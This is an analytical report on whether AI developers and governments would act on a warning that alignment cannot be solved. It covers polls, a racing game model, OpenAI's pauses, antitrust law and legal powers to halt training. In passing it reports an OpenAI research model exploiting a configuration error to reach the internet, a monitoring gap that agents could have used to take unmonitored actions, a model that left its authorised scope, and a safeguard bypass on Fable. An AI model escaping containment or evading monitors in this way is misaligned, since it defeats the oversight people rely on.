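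They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic's programme had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models were not just hype, which seems fair. Anthropic was right about the danger but may have overstated how much better the model was at finding flaws.

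Officials had acted before any of this. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement. Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so a meeting was easier to arrange. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials, so they may have known more than the public did.

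### From software flaws to alignment

A government can therefore act on an AI company's warning within hours, but several things made that easier in this case than it would be for a warning that alignment had failed.

Anthropic claimed that certain software flaws existed and that its model, Mythos, could find them. One real flaw partly supports that claim, and the people who maintain the software can check it themselves. No single finding could support the claim that alignment is impossible as strongly. When Anthropic's researchers warned in September that AI might kill everyone, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members of Congress to take them seriously.

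Acting on the Mythos warning also required little sacrifice. A bank that tightens its security loses little if the danger was exaggerated, so even the 18% in the top row would have been reason enough to act. Nobody asked the banks or the Treasury to give up AI, and some of those who took the new models seriously wanted more access to them. Kahn cites a report that, after the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to a later Anthropic model, the British government was studying how losing frontier models would harm the country.

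The same administration reacted very differently in September. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news article, reports that Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a hoax, days after Amodei had called for slower progress. The comparison is an imperfect test of credibility, because the September warning came with a request that Trump opposed on other grounds. But a warning that alignment is unsolvable would come with an even larger request, for a halt.

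The success of the Mythos warning should still make a warning that alignment is unsolvable somewhat more believable. Amodei argued that it had made AI's power and risks undeniable, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. An outsider who saw Anthropic proved right about software might reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of a false alarm from 40% to 20%. In the worked example, that raises the chance that the danger is real from 18% to 31%. A much larger adjustment would assume that Anthropic can predict whether anyone will ever solve alignment as well as it can measure what its models can do now.

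Independent witnesses could partly make up for distrust of Anthropic, since outsiders can believe them without trusting the company. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. It reported that the company's AI capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. However, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its reasoning.

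### Warnings from the staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and said neither company was acting responsibly. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

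Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and his conduct supports him. Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six months, and he left after four. Someone inventing a scare to raise the value of those shares would have waited another two months. Interia reported that some commentators still did not believe him, and he did gain a large audience. But although he praised Anthropic's understanding of the stakes, he also attacked its conduct, which would be odd if he were promoting the company.

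Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed with Coxon. In posts reproduced by Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon did by speaking out. But a company that markets itself as careful would be unlikely to choose to announce that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

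If they believe this, why are they still building AI? Coxon answered that his colleagues at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. That would explain how people can be sincerely afraid of a technology and keep developing it. It also means outsiders cannot take Anthropic's continued work as proof that its staff are calm.

These warnings are strong evidence of sincerity and much weaker evidence of danger. When a speaker stands to lose something by giving a warning, that can show he means it, but he can still be wrong. Anthropic attracts people who already fear advanced AI, and they then work alongside others who share the fear. Such a group might sincerely sound the alarm when there is no danger, so the shared fear raises the chance of a false warning just as hype would. For the same reason, three warnings from colleagues are weaker evidence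 than three from strangers.

Hubinger and Coxon were both forecasting, and neither claimed that today's models could cause extinction. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he feared the results of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with less and less human involvement. Coxon told CNN that current models could at worst do a lot of damage by hacking, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Outsiders have no past cases against which to judge such forecasts.

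### What the public makes of the warnings

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the London research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico, from 13 to 15 September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. The other 74% did not necessarily find the warnings sincere, since some may have had no opinion. The figures in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) add up to 63% who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain.

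Belief in the danger does not seem to depend on trust in the companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. At least 47% therefore held both views. People may worry for other reasons, such as the Hugging Face attack. They may also take an admission of harm more seriously than a reassurance, as they would from the tobacco executive.

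Distrust could matter more after Anthropic sounds the alarm, when it would want people to accept its account of which systems were dangerous, what rivals had to do and when it was safe to resume. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who feel this way might support a halt, but they are unlikely to let Anthropic set the terms.

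The public's fear is also broader than the one in Anthropic's plan. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. An alignment failure involves the second danger, and someone who worries mainly about criminals or hostile states might want American companies to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, found support for slowing AI development but not for stopping it.

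Even people who believe in the danger don't always treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and opinion may have shifted since.

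These polls measure what people believed after hearing from companies, former employees, politicians and journalists all at once. To learn how much the messenger matters, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to Anthropic for one group and to a university or government agency for another. Anthropic could commission that experiment now, well before it has to issue a warning.

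## Would rival companies stop?

The head of a rival company could believe Anthropic's warning and still keep developing AI, because stopping achieves little if another company builds the dangerous system anyway. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as well as on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop or continue. Let p be the chance that advanced AI is catastrophic for both if either of them builds it. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are:

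- a catastrophe costs each company 1,000, whichever of them caused it;
- if both stop, each gets 40, since they can go on selling the models they already have;
- if one builds advanced AI alone and no catastrophe follows, it gets 100 and the company left behind gets 10;
- if both build it and no catastrophe follows, each gets 50.

Imagine that they have agreed to stop. A company that keeps to the agreement gets 40. One that secretly continues has a 1 − p chance of gaining 100 and a p chance of losing 1,000, so on average it gets:

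100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

This is less than 40 when p is above 60 ÷ 1,100, or about 5.5%. Below that, each company gains by cheating, and a joint stop won't hold.

If the rival continues, stopping has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1,000p and continuing has an expected value of 50(1 − p) − 1,000p. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases because the rival will build the system regardless. Continuing is therefore better by 40(1 − p), which is more than zero at any p below 1. Even a company 90% sure of disaster would continue, because of the 10% chance that things go well.

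Above 5.5%, then, the game has two stable outcomes. If each company expects the other to stop, both stop, and if each expects the other to continue, both continue. Economists call this an assurance game. A company that is unsure what its rival will do needs a certain minimum confidence that the rival will stop before stopping is its own better choice:

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
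|---|---|
| 5% | no level is enough |
| 7% | 69% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

A warning can therefore work by raising each rival's estimate of p and its confidence that the others will stop. The higher a company's estimate of p, the less it needs to trust the others in order to stop. A public warning has an advantage over a private one because each company knows that the others have heard it too.

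A joint stop is harder to achieve with more companies. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to stop, independently of the rest, the chance that all four stop is 41%, just below the 42% needed when p is 10%. A developer whose leaders put p at 3% would continue whatever the others did, and the others might continue as a result.

The payoffs are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a joint stop holds once p reaches about 0.6%. If winning alone is worth 1,000, p has to reach 48%. In the game, p is also the same whoever builds the system, but each developer may believe that it would be more careful than its rivals, which gives it another reason to continue.

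The result also depends on the assumption that each company chooses once, in secret. If each would notice the other cheating at once and restart its own work, a cheater would no longer win alone. It would get what both get from racing, 50 − 1,050p, so a joint stop would hold once p reached about 1%. Fast detection could therefore allow a stop to hold with much less fear than it would otherwise require.

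### Cutting corners to win

Companies also decide how carefully to work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

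When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win, but it also takes more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

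Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving the teams more information could increase the risk. With two teams and the same settings, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if each knows everyone's. When the leading team can see a rival close behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead.

In this model a team can always choose total safety and accept a worse chance of winning. In a pessimistic world no team could make its AI totally safe, so the model describes the period before developers accept that they have to stop. Until then, even cautious companies would be under pressure to take more risk. The finding about information also complicates any agreement to stop. Companies need to know whether their rivals have stopped, but the checks might also reveal how capable those rivals are, and that knowledge could make the race more dangerous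 if the agreement broke down.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work more than once in the second half of 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

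OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs continued throughout, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products did too.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

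The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

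OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In the two-company game, a company never gains by stopping while its rival continues. OpenAI stopped anyway, partly because the pauses were short. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported, and a company with a lead of that size can pause for 11 days or two weeks and stay ahead. OpenAI also had its own reason to prevent a repeat. If its agents broke into another company, OpenAI would face lawsuits and lose customers, whatever its rivals were doing. The game leaves this out because its catastrophe harms both companies equally.

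OpenAI also expected to fix the problem. It paused until it had better isolation and monitoring, then resumed. It estimated that the new monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used. But a company that accepts delay and expense to repair its own systems may not be willing to give up a technology because nobody can repair it.

### What OpenAI has offered to do with others

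ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. If both companies keep this promise, it could help a future stop more than a pause of a few weeks would. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and they could also report whether a company had stopped.

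Days after Amodei's essay, though, Altman wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He accepted that pacing would slow OpenAI somewhat. He also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects will make a model much more capable.

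On 30 November he went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and thought every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

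Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond their understanding. A company that agrees has a reason to stop at some point even if it rejects Anthropic's evidence about alignment.

The essay also describes the problem in the two-company game. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". As a starting point for common standards, it proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

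This would be a shaky basis for an agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures from internal code that outsiders cannot check. The essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a company has little more reason than before to expect its rivals to stop.

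### The other developers

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, both publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such agreement is easy to give, and Musk's post, which ANI quoted as "Dario is right", doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything.

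Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, 18 days after Hassabis's statement, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google restricted access to the model at first. Its behaviour that autumn gave rivals little reason to expect it to join a halt, although the launch didn't break any promise, since Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models and Anthropic launched one that month too.

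Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less receptive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent if each company can make its own models safe. It fails if alignment is unsolvable, because Meta could not make a model safe by delaying it.

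Some of Zuckerberg's senior staff sound less relaxed. Fortune reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a July statement by AI company employees about preparing for a slowdown. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, later said that people must not agree to hand society over to AI, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The game treats each company as a single decision-maker, but a warning could persuade the researchers a company depends on before it persuades the chief executive.

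Chinese developers have a different objection. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let American companies slow down without giving up their country's lead, but a company that is behind has little to gain from an agreement that keeps it there. If a joint stop is worth 10 to such a company, the same as being left behind, instead of 40, it would cheat at any p below about 8.2%, compared with 5.5% for the leader.

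China Daily, a state newspaper, called the American proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A newspaper's view is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do if they were frightened themselves. They are still competing. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models that September and let anyone download them, as SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported. A developer that stops training new models cannot take back copies that other people have already downloaded.

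### What the companies' own rules say about stopping

Several rivals have written rules on when they would stop. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework defined these as capabilities that could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, the company would likewise stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce.

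Like Anthropic's policy, these rules bind only the company that wrote them. When they mention competitors, they mostly do so to allow less caution. OpenAI's framework said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

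Google's condition is reasonable if a safeguard only works when everyone uses it, but it can leave every company waiting for the others. No company promised in these documents to stop if its rivals did. Anthropic made a tentative offer in June 2026, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. That might reduce the pressure to cut corners by leaving fewer teams in the race. But one team would still build human-level AI, and if alignment is unsolvable, that would be enough for a catastrophe.

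OpenAI has since reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. In August it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might qualify, and according to *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the classification on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on its hacking abilities. This was consistent with its rule, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards. The rule would be a much stronger barrier if no adequate safeguards existed, but OpenAI itself would judge whether they did, and it had already said in August that it would revise the framework.

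### The legal obstacle to an agreement

Even if rival companies all wanted to stop, agreeing to do so might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat some kinds as illegal in themselves, or "per se", whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this category, and a promise by several companies not to develop new products looks much like one.

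Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a detailed scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme:

1. developers test their models for dangerous capabilities;
2. if a model fails, its developer pauses work on it;
3. the other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models;
4. researchers investigate the danger and try to reduce it;
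5. work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides independently to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract between them is the riskiest option. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

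This makes the problem in the two-company game worse. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties would make each company more confident that the others will stop. As Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. A company can legally stop alone, but in the game it has no reason to.

AI companies that agreed to halt might not be able to defend themselves in an antitrust case by citing safety. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees, while an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. A court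 might accept that distinction, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

Four AI subscribers filed the first such case on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In a proposed class action in California, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. According to Huamani, they don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Their evidence of an agreement includes the public statements of support for Amodei and the employees' statement from July. The complaint may well fail, since publicly supporting an idea is very different from making a contract. But it could make executives more careful about saying publicly that they would stop if others did, and in the game such statements are one way to build confidence.

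### Would an exemption help?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request by Anthropic that regulators explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies or grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

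Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, opposed letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind such an exemption.

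Other critics said no exemption was necessary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and that they had already been working together for several weeks. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

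Both men are probably right about ordinary safety work. In a 2014 statement, the two agencies reassured companies that they can share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter also assumes that a company can make its own product safe. If alignment is unsolvable, it can't, and companies would need to agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which the existing guidance doesn't clearly permit.

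Companies could try to reduce the legal risk through how they draft an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would look more favorably on the joint research, but that agreement would do much less to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

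Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which they describe a plan and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, invited frontier developers to come in with specific concerns. Approval would help, but it would not prevent private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

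Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, although in June he thought it the least likely to come soon. If a law required developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds, plaintiffs could hardly call it a conspiracy when companies complied. American developers would also have more reason to expect one another to stop, though the law could not give them the same confidence about developers in China.

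## Would governments order a halt?

If a law made every developer stop at once, no company would have to rely on its rivals' promises. A government would need to have the legal power to order that halt, be willing to use it, and act before anyone builds a dangerous system.

The order also has to cover training. If a government only blocks a model's release, the developer can still use the model internally, perhaps to build the next one. Most existing government powers apply to releases, as do many of the new ones under discussion.

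### American powers over training

No American law clearly lets the president stop a company from training an AI model. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo, reviews the statutes that the government might use to license the creation of frontier models. It concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, though several existing laws could authorize parts of one.

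The most promising option was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In theory, the president could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order companies that didn't to prioritise other work over frontier models. LawAI thought this unlikely, because it would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before, and no president has used the law's power to allocate resources since the end of the Cold War.

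In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the Act could support even compulsory testing before a release, because Congress wrote it to make industry produce what the military needs. LawAI had called a similar objection legally dubious, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule. The Act also expires periodically. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, noted an extension that ran only through September 2026, so any later order would depend on Congress renewing the Act again.

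The Act also allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI's examples include agreements to pause or pace the growth of training runs. A president could therefore give willing companies much of the legal protection they lack without waiting for Congress, but could not use this provision to force a company to join.

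AEI's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI*, a commentary on an earlier call for a pause, found no clear basis for a pause in the president's emergency powers and concluded that Congress would probably have to create the authority to order one. One obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using his emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials".

Even a new law would face challenges in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines three possible claims: that restricting AI research violates free speech, that an agency has exceeded its authority or ignored required procedures, and that the government has denied a company due process. Congress can reduce the second risk by explicitly giving the agency power to halt training. The Supreme Court has said that agencies need clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance, and stopping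 frontier AI would be one.

Individual states could try to act first. In September 2026 Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Florida succeeded, the restriction would cover development as well as releases, but only at OpenAI.

### How the government switched off Claude Fable 5

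The federal government has already forced a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable model it was based on, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

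The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around safeguards that could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Some observers suspected it was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Defense Department.

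Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The department had relied on export law, which lets it privately tell a company that a transaction now needs a licence. It usually does this to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

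The order's legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce could argue that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But its existing rules do not treat a potential transfer of technology as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, presumably because it thought the law didn't already cover it. A legal technology firm sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

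The episode shows that a willing administration can act within hours on doubtful legal authority, and that a company may comply long before a court rules. Ordering a halt to training this way would be much harder. Export law covers what reaches foreigners, so it gives Commerce no obvious power to stop American staff from training a model in an American data centre. Commerce could forbid foreign employees to handle the weights, which would slow the work because frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a ban might also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

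### What the European Union can do

European law is clearer, but it covers only the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

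These powers apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, but regulators cannot use them to stop training in California, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could train a dangerous model and use it only internally in the United States. The prospect of losing European sales may discourage a company from building a model that it could not release there, but it will matter less to a company that wants the model mainly to speed up its own research.

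### Willingness in Washington

Through 2026 Trump preferred voluntary measures. In early June he signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In September he rejected calls to put the brakes on AI.

On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still help if outside auditors find problems early, but a company could leave as soon as staying became expensive.

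A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Clayton had promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. So in early December the administration was investigating the problem but had no published plan for ordering a halt.

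Congress had not acted either. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On the 16th, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of passing anything before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in the elections on 3 November, and will take control of both in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This gives politicians a reason to act, though it is weak evidence that voters want a halt. The question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for many local reasons.

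The new majority is still too small to impose a halt by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A binding halt before Trump leaves office in January 2029 would therefore require either his agreement or many Republicans voting against him.

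Some Republicans do want stronger rules. One of the three co-chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican, and another Republican, Jay Obernolte, co-wrote the main House proposal on frontier models. But supporting audits and incident reports is a much smaller step than voting to stop an industry.

### Public support for a pause or a ban

Support for stopping AI depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults on a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and estimated that 51% of the public would support one and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour, using several wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain part of the difference.

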